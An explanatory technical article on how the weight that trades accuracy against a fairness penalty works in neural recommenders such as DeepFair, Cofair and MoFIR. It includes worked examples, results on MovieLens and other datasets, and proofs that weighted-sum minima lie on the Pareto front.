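# One trade-off weight between accuracy and fairness in neural recommenders, and how its default value is chosen

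## What do the two losses measure, and what does the weight do?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that ranks items such as films, products or jobs for each user, based on what people have rated, clicked or bought. Developers have mostly trained and judged these systems on accuracy, meaning how well they predict what each user likes. An accurate system can still treat some people or sellers badly. *Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 260 works, gives the examples of a job recommender that disproportionately offers low-paid jobs to protected groups and a shop that gives very little exposure to products that are equally good but less popular. *DeepFair* (Bobadilla, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) describes how the harm can grow when minority users lose confidence in poor recommendations, use the system less, and so receive even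 worse ones.

A recommender learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong its current predictions are. A common way to make it fairer is to add a fairness penalty to this accuracy loss. The penalty is a term that grows as the system treats users, items or groups less equally. Researchers combine the two in a weighted sum so that ordinary training has one number to minimise, which is called scalarisation. The trade-off weight determines how much each term counts, and someone has to choose its value. What a given value means depends on what the two terms measure.

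### From a table of ratings to a score

A recommender learns from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell holds a rating, or a mark for a click or purchase, and most cells are empty. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (Chen, Chen and Zhao, 2026) uses a version of MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings common in fairness experiments. That version has 6,040 users, 3,706 films and about a million ratings, so more than 95% of the cells are empty. The recommender predicts a score for each empty cell and sorts each user's items by that score.

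Matrix factorisation, for years the standard method, gives each user a short list of numbers (a vector, pᵤ) and each item a vector of the same length (qᵢ). The predicted score is their dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

r̂ᵤᵢ = pᵤ · qᵢ = pᵤ₁qᵢ₁ + pᵤ₂qᵢ₂ + …

A user with the vector (1, 1) and a film with the vector (1, 2) give 1×1 + 1×2 = 3. Training finds vector entries that reproduce the known ratings, and these entries come to represent unlabelled tastes and qualities. Many versions also add one number per user and one per item, to allow for generous raters and widely liked films.

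He, Nie and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering*, replaced the dot product with a neural network that takes the two vectors as input and learns how to combine them. They argued that a fixed dot product can put similar users in the wrong places relative to one another, and showed that matrix factorisation is a special case of their framework. It is less clear whether the extra freedom helps. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020) reports that a carefully configured dot product largely outperforms the learned network and needs much less computation to run. The dispute hardly matters for the trade-off weight. Both designs turn vectors into scores and learn by making small corrections to those vectors, so the same losses work with either.

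### Two ways to measure accuracy

Where users give ratings, the usual accuracy loss is the squared error

(rᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤᵢ)²

averaged over the known ratings, where rᵤᵢ is the real rating. Predicting 3 for a film that the user rated 4 costs 1, and predicting 3 for a film rated 5 costs 4, so large misses dominate.

Most feedback, however, consists of clicks, views and purchases. A click shows some interest, but the lack of one may mean dislike or may mean that the user never saw the item. Labelling every unclicked item 0 runs into trouble, as Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues point out in *BPR* (2012): a model flexible enough to fit those labels exactly would predict 0 for all the items it is supposed to rank. Their alternative, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, compares items in pairs. For a user u, an item i that the user chose and an item j that the user did not, the loss is

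−ln σ(r̂ᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤⱼ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the model's estimate of the probability that the user prefers i to j. If the chosen item scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13. The loss rises to about 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the chosen item scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, which suits a system that outputs a ranking rather than ratings.

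### Three kinds of fairness penalty

Fairness has no universally accepted measure comparable to squared error. Li and colleagues treat the lack of a consensus definition as established, and cite proofs that some definitions cannot hold at the same time. Group fairness compares groups, such as women and men, while individual fairness requires that similar individuals receive similar treatment, and a system can satisfy either without satisfying the other. Recommenders add a further complication because they affect the people who provide the items as well as the people who use them. For example, sellers want exposure, while buyers want good suggestions.

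One kind of penalty measures a gap in prediction error between groups of users. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, proposed several, of which the best known is value unfairness. For each item j, take the average predicted score minus the average real rating within the disadvantaged group, and call it dⱼ. Do the same for everyone else and call that Dⱼ. Over n items,

value unfairness = (1/n) Σⱼ |dⱼ − Dⱼ|

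Suppose a course recommender underestimates women's interest in a computing course by half a point and overestimates men's by half a point. The gap for that course is |−0.5 − 0.5| = 1. If it overestimated both by half a point, the gap would be 0, because the penalty does not count errors that are the same for both groups.

Penalties on exposure look at the items' side. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, convert the scores in a user's list into shares of attention. Item i's share eᵢ is exp(scoreᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(score) over the whole list, so high-scoring items take most of it. With a minority group a of items and a majority group b,

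exposure penalty = ½ (average eᵢ in a − average eᵢ in b)²

If one minority item has score 0 and two majority items have score 1, the shares are 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, the group averages differ by 0.27, and the penalty is about 0.036. The penalty uses shares because they change smoothly with the scores, which gives training a slope to follow. Counting how often items appear in the lists would be more direct, but a count jumps when an item enters or leaves a list and provides no such slope. Zhang and colleagues also have a version that compares only the exposure gained in the top K places, reasoning that a decision-maker may never look further down.

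The adversarial penalty works on the user vector itself. A second network, the adversary D, receives the vector eᵤ and tries to guess a sensitive attribute aᵤ such as gender. Chen and colleagues define the penalty as

adversarial penalty = −Σᵤ CE(D(eᵤ), aᵤ)

where CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly D guesses. Training alternates. The adversary adjusts itself to guess better, which raises the penalty, and then the recommender adjusts the user vectors to spoil the guesses, which lowers it. A perfect adversary puts the penalty at 0, and one that can only say "fifty-fifty" puts it at −0.69 per user, so this penalty takes negative values and lower still means fairer.

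Chen and colleagues also link this contest to demographic parity, which requires average predictions to be equal across groups. Using a simplified penalty without logarithms, they prove that the gap between the groups cannot exceed the best adversary's score. This bound is uninformative by itself, because an adversary that ignores its input already scores 1 and the gap can never exceed 1. However, the steps of the proof imply a tighter bound, in which the gap is at most the best score minus 1. The gap is therefore zero when no adversary can do better than one that ignores its input.

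These penalties are not interchangeable. On simulated course ratings, Yao and Huang found that training against a demographic-parity gap cut that gap from 0.362 to 0.251 but raised value unfairness from 0.649 to 0.697. They consider parity a poor target where tastes differ by gender. The same weight, such as 0.5, may therefore push a system in different directions depending on which penalty it multiplies.

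All three remain in use. The software toolkit *FairDiverse* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) has a category for recommenders with an added fairness term in the loss. Chen and colleagues' 2026 system uses the pairwise loss with an adversary and offers five levels of fairness. In one test, moving from the mildest level to the strictest reduced the gap between men's and women's recommendations by about 30%, from 0.271 to 0.189. It also reduced ranking accuracy by about 5%, from 0.202 to 0.191 on NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for hits near the top of the first ten places.

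### Two ways to write the same loss

Write A for the accuracy loss and F for the fairness penalty. Some papers use a trade-off weight β between 0 and 1:

loss = β·A + (1 − β)·F

Others leave the accuracy loss alone and put a penalty coefficient λ on the fairness term:

loss = A + λ·F

To convert, divide the β form by β, which must be greater than 0. The result is A + ((1 − β)/β)·F. Dividing a loss by a positive constant changes its height everywhere in the same proportion and leaves its lowest point where it was, so the two forms have the same best model when

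λ = (1 − β)/β, or equally β = 1/(1 + λ)

| β | λ | Relative weight of the two terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | fairness penalty counts nine times as much |
| 0.5 | 1 | equal multipliers |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | accuracy loss counts nine times as much |

At β = 1, the coefficient λ is 0 and the loss includes only accuracy. No finite λ corresponds to β = 0, because the loss then includes only fairness. Yao and Huang add their fairness penalty to the accuracy loss without a multiplier, which is equivalent to λ = 1 and β = 0.5.

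The conversion is useful because published coefficients vary enormously. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) reports λ = 0.001 on an adversarial penalty, equivalent to β = 0.999, as an efficient setting, with a 101.5% gain in fairness for a 2.1% loss of utility. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) has two penalties and tries coefficients from 0 to 5 on each; λ = 5 on a single penalty would be β = 0.17. Zhang and colleagues use coefficients of up to a billion. A larger coefficient does not necessarily mean that a paper gives fairness higher priority, because the penalties are in different units.

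Papers define the weight differently, so a value such as 0.9 copied from one paper into another's code may have the opposite of the intended effect. In *DeepFair*, a recommender that takes the weight as an input, a high β favours accuracy, as in the formula above. *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2025) multiplies the fairness term by α and the accuracy loss by 1 − α, so a high value favours fairness. Its matrix-factorisation models use α = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 on three datasets, which correspond to β = 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) evaluates finished recommenders with a parameter α that also gives fairness full priority at 1. In Chen and colleagues' system, β is the strength of a third term.

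### One training step

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss at a user vector points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the vector a small step in the opposite direction, with the step size set by the learning rate.

In the earlier example, the user (1, 1) has a predicted rating of 3 for the film (1, 2). If the user's real rating is 2.5, the prediction is 0.5 too high and the accuracy loss is 0.5² = 0.25. Suppose predictions for the other group are a full point too high on this film and stay fixed. The fairness penalty is the value-unfairness gap on this one film, squared to make it smooth, which gives (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.

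The accuracy gradient is 2 × 0.5 × (1, 2) = (1, 2). Going against it lowers the prediction towards the true 2.5. The fairness gradient is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × (1, 2) = (−1, −2), and going against that raises the prediction, so that this user's error comes to match the other group's. The two pull in exactly opposite directions. The weighted gradient is β(1, 2) + (1 − β)(−1, −2), and with a learning rate of 0.1 one step gives:

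| β | Weighted gradient | New user vector | New prediction | Accuracy loss | Fairness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.8, 1.6) | (0.92, 0.84) | 2.6 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 3.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | (−0.8, −1.6) | (1.08, 1.16) | 3.4 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

In this example, the learning rate happens to take the vector to the minimum of the weighted loss in one step, so the predictions of 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4 are the final compromises. The standstill at 0.5 occurs because the invented numbers make the two gradients start at equal length and both errors are in squared rating points. Neither condition usually holds in a real system.

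In the example, the penalty at β = 0.1 achieves equality by making this user's prediction worse. If training could also have changed the other group's vectors, it could have corrected both errors and brought both losses to zero. Some of the apparent conflict between accuracy and fairness is avoidable in this way. When Yao and Huang trained on simulated ratings from a skewed sample, the value-unfairness penalty reduced value unfairness from 0.649 to 0.245 and prediction error from 0.317 to 0.130. On real MovieLens ratings, it reduced value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223 and left the error practically unchanged.

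The two forms of the loss have the same lowest point, but they need different learning rates to follow the same path to it. At λ = 9, the counterpart of β = 0.1, the gradient is (1, 2) + 9(−1, −2) = (−8, −16), ten times as long as in the β form. The same learning rate of 0.1 would move the prediction from 3 to 7, and later steps would overshoot further. Dividing the learning rate by ten restores the path taken in the β form.

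### Which compromises are worth having

Different weights produce different models, and comparing them takes two numbers per model. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness and strictly better on one of them. A model is Pareto-optimal if no available model dominates it, which means that nobody can improve one of its two scores without worsening the other. The set of Pareto-optimal pairs of scores is the trade-off curve, or Pareto front. Four invented models make the point, with lower numbers better in both columns:

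| Model | Accuracy error | Unfairness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | Pareto-optimal |
| B | 0.84 | 0.18 | Pareto-optimal |
| C | 0.92 | 0.10 | Pareto-optimal |
| D | 0.88 | 0.20 | dominated by B |

Model B is better than model D however much one values fairness, because it is both more accurate and fairer. Choosing among A, B and C requires judging how much accuracy a given reduction in unfairness is worth, which the definition of Pareto optimality doesn't specify. A model that truly minimises the weighted sum, with both weights above zero, is always Pareto-optimal, so changing β moves the choice along the curve.

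A model is Pareto-optimal only relative to the models it is compared with, so a fifth model might dominate A, B and C. Rampisela and colleagues note that finding the complete curve would mean comparing every possible set of recommendations, which is not feasible. They approximate it from test data by starting with the most relevant lists possible and swapping in under-exposed items one at a time. They observe that much other work shows only that a new method dominates older ones, not how far it is from the best attainable result.

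Whether one model dominates another can also depend on the measure of accuracy. On MovieLens-1M, Kheya and colleagues added their penalty to a neural recommender and reduced the difference between the mix of film genres recommended to men and to women from 0.310 to 0.150. NDCG over the first 50 places rose from 0.134 to 0.136, so the penalised model dominates the original by that measure. But the hit ratio over the same 50 places fell from 0.911 to 0.833, so neither model dominates the other when accuracy is measured that way.

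## How can a neural recommender take the weight as an input?

Each value of β normally needs its own training run, because the weight changes the training loss. Trying many values therefore takes a lot of computation. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* covers all hundred combinations of ten values for each of its two penalty coefficients, on a small MovieLens dataset. A company that wants to change the balance after launch has to retrain the model.

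A neural recommender can take the weight as an input alongside the user and the item, so that one trained network can handle any value of the weight. DeepFair, a recommender by Bobadilla and colleagues, works this way. It turns ratings and demographic data into two indexes of taste, factorises the ratings, and then trains a small network on the results.

### Turning ratings into an index of taste

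DeepFair needs to know how far each film appeals to one group more than to another. Take women as the minority group. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as a like, a 1 or 2 as a dislike, and a 3 as indifference. The men's score for a film is

(men who liked it − men who disliked it) / (men who liked or disliked it)

and the women's score is the same fraction for women. The item minority index, IM, is the men's score minus the women's, so a positive value marks a film that men liked more. Bobadilla and colleagues also set a minimum of five votes for each side of the subtraction.

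The user minority index, UM, is the average of the IM values of the films a person has rated, each multiplied by the person's rating minus 3. Liking a "masculine" film raises the index, and so does disliking a "feminine" one. The calculation does not use the person's own gender.

A toy example in the paper has three men, two women and four films. The last row below shows the result of the printed formula for the same ratings.

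| | Film a | Film b | Film c | Film d | UM in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 5 | 2 | – | 4 | 0.48 |
| Man 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Man 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Woman 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | −0.72 |
| Woman 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −0.94 |
| IM in the example | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | |
| IM from the formula | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1.33 | |

For man 1, the sum is (5−3)×1 + (2−3)×(−1) + (4−3)×(−0.6) = 2.4, which Bobadilla and colleagues divide by 5 to get 0.48. He scores lower than the other men because he liked film d, which the women preferred.

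The two IM rows disagree because the example uses a different divisor from the formula. All three men liked film a and both women disliked it, so the formula gives 1 − (−1) = 2. In the example, Bobadilla and colleagues subtract the women's net likes from the men's and divide by all five voters, which gives 1. The difference matters when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose 70 men and 30 women rate a film and everyone likes it. The formula gives 0, since neither group prefers it. The example's method gives (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4 and labels the film masculine because more men rated it. The formula fits the stated aim of comparing proportions, but its values run from −2 to 2, while the paper gives the range as −1 to 1. Halving the formula would correct the range and give 1 for film a, as in the example.

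On MovieLens-1M, 84% of men had a positive user index, but only 67% of women had a negative one, so the index places the tastes of about a third of the women on the masculine side. Bobadilla and colleagues consider this a strength because the system follows people's preferences rather than their demographic label.

### A network that predicts errors

The next stage is ordinary matrix factorisation, which gives each user and film a vector of 30 numbers. These vectors then stay fixed. The last stage is a neural network with 61 inputs (the user's 30 numbers, the film's 30 numbers and β), layers of 80 and 10 units, and a single output. It has fewer than 6,000 adjustable parameters, which is very few by current standards.

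The output is a predicted error, where most recommenders would have a predicted rating. For each known rating, Bobadilla and colleagues calculate two errors and blend them:

accuracy error = (rᵤᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)²

fairness error = (IM′ᵢ − UM′ᵤ)²

target = β × accuracy error + (1 − β) × fairness error

The primes mark indexes rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because films and users have differently shaped distributions. The two errors remain on different scales. The third line is the label that the network learns to reproduce, although the paper calls it the loss. Training minimises the mean absolute difference between the network's output and this label.

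Man 1's rating of film a is 5. Suppose the factorisation predicts 4.4, so the accuracy error is 0.36. If rescaling maps the lowest index in the toy example to 0 and the highest to 1, film a's rescaled index is 1 and man 1's is about 0.81, so the fairness error is about 0.04. The target is then 0.04 at β = 0, 0.20 at β = 0.5 and 0.36 at β = 1.

Each rating gives the network eleven examples, each with a different β and a different target. Bobadilla and colleagues describe the β values as eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, but eleven evenly spaced values need steps of 0.1. Their total of 13,299,000 examples supports the count of eleven, since it is eleven times the 1,209,000 ratings they report. The number of ratings also looks like a slip, since Chen and colleagues list 1,000,209 for the same dataset. The experiment used 70% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for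 testing.

To make recommendations, an operator fixes β and runs the network on every film the user has not rated. The system then recommends the films with the lowest predicted blended error (ten in the experiments).

### What happened on MovieLens-1M

Bobadilla and colleagues ran the system once with gender as the minority attribute and once with age, dividing users at 45. The curves had the same shape both times. As β rose, the average accuracy error of the ten recommended films fell, and the fairness error rose for both groups. The paper plots these curves but doesn't tabulate the values. Bobadilla and colleagues picked 0.4 as the best balance from a rescaled version of the curves, and suggested 0.5 as a default.

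The fairness error in these plots is the difference between the user's index and the average index of the ten films. The average doesn't show how much the films vary, so five strongly masculine films and five equally feminine ones would give a neutral user a fairness error of zero.

The journal version of Bobadilla and colleagues' paper came out in November 2020, although the journal's own citation gives 2021. It has the same equations, toy example and results as the preprint, including the steps of 0.2 and the doubtful rating count. The preprint describes MovieLens as biased towards female and young users, which the journal version corrects to male and young.

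More importantly, the preprint's abstract claims a balance "without knowing demographic information about the users", while the journal abstract limits this claim to the recommendation stage. The limit is necessary because calculating the film indexes requires the gender or age of many users. The list of contributions added to the end of the journal version omits the limit.

### What β changes in DeepFair

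In DeepFair, the vectors and both errors for every rated film are already fixed when the network starts to learn. Changing β only moves the network's target along a straight line from one error to the other. The factorisation predicts the same ratings at every β, including any bias in them, but the system picks different films. In a recommender trained on a weighted sum, by contrast, β determines how two competing gradients move the user's vector. In this respect, DeepFair is more like a re-ranker, which reorders another model's suggestions, than a recommender trained with a fairness penalty.

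The network could work without β as an input. The fairness error needs no prediction, since a film's index is known and a user's index comes from that user's own ratings. Only the accuracy error of an unrated film has to be estimated. If the network estimated that error alone, anyone could calculate the blend for any β with a multiplication and an addition. Training on eleven copies of each rating uses computation to teach the network that the blend is linear in β.

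The ranking rule has a stranger consequence. At β = 1 the system recommends the films whose ratings it expects to predict best, and the predicted rating itself plays no part. Take two invented films:

| | Predicted rating | Expected squared error | Usual rank | DeepFair's rank at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film X | 4.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| Film Y | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

DeepFair puts film Y first because its prediction for that film has high confidence, even though the prediction is that the user will dislike it. Bobadilla and colleagues describe β = 1 as 100% accuracy, but "predictability" would be a better word. Similarly, the falling accuracy curve shows that the network can find films with small prediction errors, which is what the rule selects for, but not whether users would enjoy them. A ranking score such as NDCG would have tested that, but the paper reports none.

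Bobadilla and colleagues' simpler method avoids this problem. It discards films whose index falls on the wrong side of a threshold, then ranks the rest by predicted rating. They found the two methods gave results of similar quality, and preferred the network mainly because the simpler method requires knowing which group a user belongs to.

At β = 0 the system picks films whose index matches the user's, so a woman whose past ratings lean feminine gets feminine films. This is arguably fair, since it stops majority taste from crowding out hers. But it differs from demographic parity, and it could widen the difference between men's and women's recommendations.

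### Using the weight in the loss as well

*Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* (Dosovitskiy, 2020) describes work at Google in which training draws the loss coefficients at random for each example. The same values go into the loss and into the network as inputs. The first applications were image compression, where file size trades off against picture quality, and artistic restyling of photographs.

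Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, brought the method to fair classifiers. They train one network h to minimise the average, over randomly drawn penalty coefficients λ, of

prediction loss of h(x, λ) + λ × fairness penalty of h(·, λ)

When the drawn λ is 0.1, the gradient mostly improves accuracy, and when it is 5, the gradient pushes much harder towards equality. The network uses the same parameters for both values, so it can do well on both only if its behaviour depends on the λ it receives. DeepFair's network, by contrast, minimises the same absolute error whatever β is.

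Taufiq and colleagues estimate that training a single model cuts computation by a factor of ten or more compared with training many separate models. In theory, the single model performs as well as separately trained ones if it has enough capacity. They concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice, though their experiments produced trade-off curves consistent with those from separate training.

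A related design blends whole networks. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, keep two complete sets of parameters, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness, and build the model for a setting α from a point on the line between them:

θ = (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂

Training draws a random α between 0 and 1 for each batch and minimises the accuracy loss plus α times the fairness penalty. By the chain rule, the gradient is scaled by 1 − α for ω₁ and by α for ω₂, so batches with a small α mostly shape ω₁. An extra loss term penalises similarity between ω₁ and ω₂.

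This takes twice the memory and, on average over four tabular datasets, 36% more training time than one fixed model. On an employment dataset the flexible model trained in 4.25 seconds and a fixed one in 3.53, so a hundred fixed models would need about 353 seconds. (The text of the paper compares 3.53 seconds with 425, which swaps the two columns of its own timing table.)

Both of those systems classify people or images. *Toward Pareto Efficient Fairness-Utility Trade-off in Recommendation through Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduces MoFIR, a recommender that learns by trial and reward. Its network takes a summary of the user's recent history and the two weights as input, and proposes a list of items. It receives one reward when the user responds to the items and another when the list includes enough less popular ones, and the weights determine how much each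 reward counts. The user and item vectors come from matrix factorisation and stay fixed, as in DeepFair, but here the weights affect what the network learns to recommend.

Ge and colleagues trained one model per dataset and then changed only the weight on utility. Each cell below shows NDCG over the first 20 places and then the share of popular items in the list, both as percentages.

| Dataset | Weight 1.0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
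|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K (films) | 14.7 / 100 | 14.4 / 89 | 1.6 / 23 |
| Ciao (product reviews) | 5.8 / 81 | 3.5 / 34 | 1.6 / 17 |
| Etsy (online shop) | 19.8 / 82 | 9.8 / 64 | 4.4 / 23 |

Lowering the weight always brings more of the less popular items into the list, but the effect is very uneven. Going from 1.0 to 0.5 reduces NDCG by 2% on MovieLens, 40% on Ciao and 51% on Etsy. On MovieLens, almost all the change happens somewhere between 0.5 and 0.1, where someone adjusting the weight by feel could easily overshoot.

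### Cofair's five levels

Cofair, a system by Chen and colleagues, replaces the continuous weight with five numbered levels. It feeds the user vector from an ordinary recommender into both a shared layer and an adapter. The shared layer extracts what is useful at every level, while the adapter, a small single-layer network, adjusts for one particular level. An output layer then combines the two results into a new user vector for that level, so the predicted scores change with the level, unlike in DeepFair. After training, Cofair changes levels by switching adapters.

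For each level, the training loss adds the pairwise accuracy loss to an adversarial penalty with its own coefficient. Training adjusts these coefficients as it goes, so an operator chooses a level from 1 to 5 and never handles a β. The total loss averages over the levels and adds a third term, the user-level regularisation:

Σᵤ Σₜ softplus(user u's penalty at level t+1 − user u's penalty at level t), with softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ)

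Without this term, a stricter level could improve the group average while making things worse for some individuals. The term adds 1.31 to the loss if a user's penalty rises by 1 from one level to the next, 0.69 if the penalty stays the same, and 0.31 if it falls by 1. Chen and colleagues present a theorem that no user's fairness gets worse at a stricter level, but their proof assumes that training drives this term low enough to rule out any such case. In practice, the term is only one part of the loss, so training can make fairness worse for a few users if that lowers the rest of the loss enough. The term therefore discourages such cases but doesn't guarantee against them.

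The experiments used MovieLens-1M and a sample from the music service Last.fm with 48,386 listeners and about 2.3 million interactions, with gender as the sensitive attribute. On MovieLens, Chen and colleagues counted any rating as a positive interaction, so accuracy means predicting which films people will rate, whether or not they like them. Cofair had the best trade-off curve in 15 of 16 comparisons with four earlier fairness methods, each of which was retrained for every point on its curve.

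The results by level cover the settings between the mildest and the strictest. The group gap is the difference between men's and women's top-ten recommendations.

| Level | NDCG@10 | Group gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2015 | 0.2707 |
| 2 | 0.1996 | 0.2508 |
| 3 | 0.1980 | 0.2329 |
| 4 | 0.1987 | 0.2017 |
| 5 | 0.1913 | 0.1891 |

The gap shrinks at every step, as intended, but the effect on accuracy varies a good deal. Going from level 1 to level 4 reduces the gap by 25% and NDCG by 1.4%, while the last step reduces the gap by a further 6% and NDCG by 3.7%. Level 3 is a poor compromise despite being the middle level, because level 4 is both fairer and very slightly more accurate. No other level is beaten on both measures.

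The same test included versions of Cofair with one component removed. Without the adapters, all five levels gave identical results. When the user-level regularisation was removed instead, the strictest level reached an NDCG of 0.2028 with a gap of 0.2068, better on both measures than levels 1, 2 and 3 of the full system. The full system spreads its levels more widely and reaches smaller gaps, but users at the milder levels get less accurate recommendations as a result.

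### What one training run saves

Chen and colleagues report the time per epoch (one pass through the training data) and the number of epochs each method needed. Multiplying the two for MovieLens-1M, with a matrix-factorisation recommender as the base, gives about 36 seconds for Cofair and between 135 and 1,105 seconds for the four methods that need retraining. But Cofair was slower than the fastest rival on Last.fm, at about 989 seconds against 623, with a base recommender that passes information along the network of users and items. Each Cofair epoch trains five adapters, and on Last.fm the smaller number of epochs did not make up for that extra work.

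Avoiding retraining matters more in industry than in these small experiments. In *Controllable Multi-Objective Re-ranking with Policy Hypernetworks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) worked on the Chinese shopping app Taobao. They note that retraining an industrial model takes hours or even days, and that the right weights can change during a holiday sale. Their system uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network. It takes the weights for goals such as clicks, variety of sellers and exposure for new content, and generates part of the re-ranking model to suit them. That part is kept small, such as the last few layers, because the full model can reach 50 gigabytes.

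In a live test with randomly varied weights, raising a goal's weight from 0 to 1 changed the measure for that goal by 1.4% to 7%, depending on the goal. The changes were small partly because the model only chose 10 items from 20 candidates, which left little room to change what people saw.

### Someone still picks the number

Someone still has to choose the weight for a model that accepts any weight. Chen, Li and colleagues say that finding the best weights at serving time is "beyond the scope" of their system. For the week-long comparison with Taobao's existing pipeline, they set the weights by hand while the app was running. Clicks per user rose by 0.62% and the exposure of new content by 4.27%. Whether that was the right balance between the two depends on what Taobao wanted.

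Han and colleagues argue for adjustable models partly because the right balance varies. They suggest that cancer prediction should favour accuracy, and that expectations of fairness in hiring may be stronger in Germany than in North America. These are good reasons to let the setting differ from place to place, but they aren't enough to determine which α a hospital or an employer should enter.

Single-run training lets a developer compare the results of many settings before choosing one, where previously each setting required its own training run. The results still have sampling error. Taufiq and colleagues bound this error with Hoeffding's inequality, under which a classifier's accuracy measured on n people is within √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)) of its true value with at least 95% probability. That is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 1.4 for 10,000. Neighbouring settings on a fine scale may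 differ by less than this, and then a developer cannot tell from the test data which is more accurate.

The value of β can't be left open either. It is one of the 61 inputs that DeepFair's network needs to rank films, so the developer has to supply it if the operator doesn't.

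## Why does sweeping the weight trace a trade-off curve, and which points does it miss?

Developers usually compare weights with a sweep, in which they train or run the model at a series of values of β and plot the accuracy loss against the fairness penalty for each one. In theory, every plotted point lies on the trade-off curve, and the points move along it in order as β rises. A short proof shows this, assuming that training finds the best possible model at each weight. The proof doesn't show whether the sweep reaches every part of the curve.

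### Every minimum lies on the curve

Write A(θ) and F(θ) for the accuracy loss and fairness penalty of a model with parameters θ. Let θ* be a model with the lowest possible value of βA + (1 − β)F, for some β strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that another model θ′ dominated it. Then A(θ′) ≤ A(θ*) and F(θ′) ≤ F(θ*), and at least one of these inequalities is strict. Multiplying the first by β and the second by 1 − β, which are both positive, and adding them gives

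βA(θ′) + (1 − β)F(θ′) < βA(θ*) + (1 − β)F(θ*)

No model has a lower weighted sum than θ*, so no model dominates it, which means θ* is Pareto-optimal. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of A or F, so it applies to neural networks as well as to a short list of finished models.

At the endpoints, training can return a model that is only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model is strictly better on both measures. For example, if two models tie for the lowest accuracy loss at β = 1, training may return the less fair one. A weight slightly below 1 breaks the tie in favour of the fairer model.

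The order of the points follows from comparing two weights. The algebra is simpler with the penalty coefficient λ = (1 − β)/β. Take two coefficients with λ₁ > λ₂, and let their best models have losses (A₁, F₁) and (A₂, F₂). Each model is at least as good as the other at its own coefficient:

A₁ + λ₁F₁ ≤ A₂ + λ₁F₂

A₂ + λ₂F₂ ≤ A₁ + λ₂F₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (λ₁ − λ₂)F₁ ≤ (λ₁ − λ₂)F₂, so F₁ ≤ F₂. The second line then gives A₂ ≤ A₁ − λ₂(F₂ − F₁) ≤ A₁. A lower λ corresponds to a higher β, so increasing β never raises the accuracy loss at the minimum and never lowers the fairness penalty there. Both may stay the same over a wide range of weights.

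Developers can use this to check their results. If a higher β produces a higher accuracy loss, either training missed the minimum or the plot shows something other than the two losses.

### The weight as an exchange rate

Plot the accuracy loss a on the horizontal axis and the fairness penalty f on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted sum c lie on the straight line βa + (1 − β)f = c. Minimising the sum means sliding this line towards the origin until it only just touches the set of achievable points. Where the trade-off curve is smooth, it has the same slope as the line at the point of contact:

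slope = −β/(1 − β) = −1/λ

At β = 0.9 the slope is −9, so accepting 0.001 more accuracy loss near the chosen model would reduce the fairness penalty by about 0.009. At β = 0.5, the same increase would reduce it by about 0.001. The weight therefore sets the slope, and the fairness reached at that slope depends on the shape of the curve.

The film example from the first section shows how this works. Let x be the amount by which the prediction exceeds the user's real rating. The accuracy loss is x² and the fairness penalty is (1 − x)². The weighted sum βx² + (1 − β)(1 − x)² has the derivative

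2βx − 2(1 − β)(1 − x)

which is zero at x = 1 − β. The best model at weight β therefore has the losses ((1 − β)², β²).

| β | x | Accuracy loss | Fairness penalty | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 | −0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −2.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −9 |

As β changes, the penalty changes at the rate 2β and the accuracy loss at the rate −2(1 − β). Their ratio is −β/(1 − β), which matches the geometry. Moving β from 0 to 1 takes x through every value from 1 to 0, so this sweep reaches every point on the trade-off curve.

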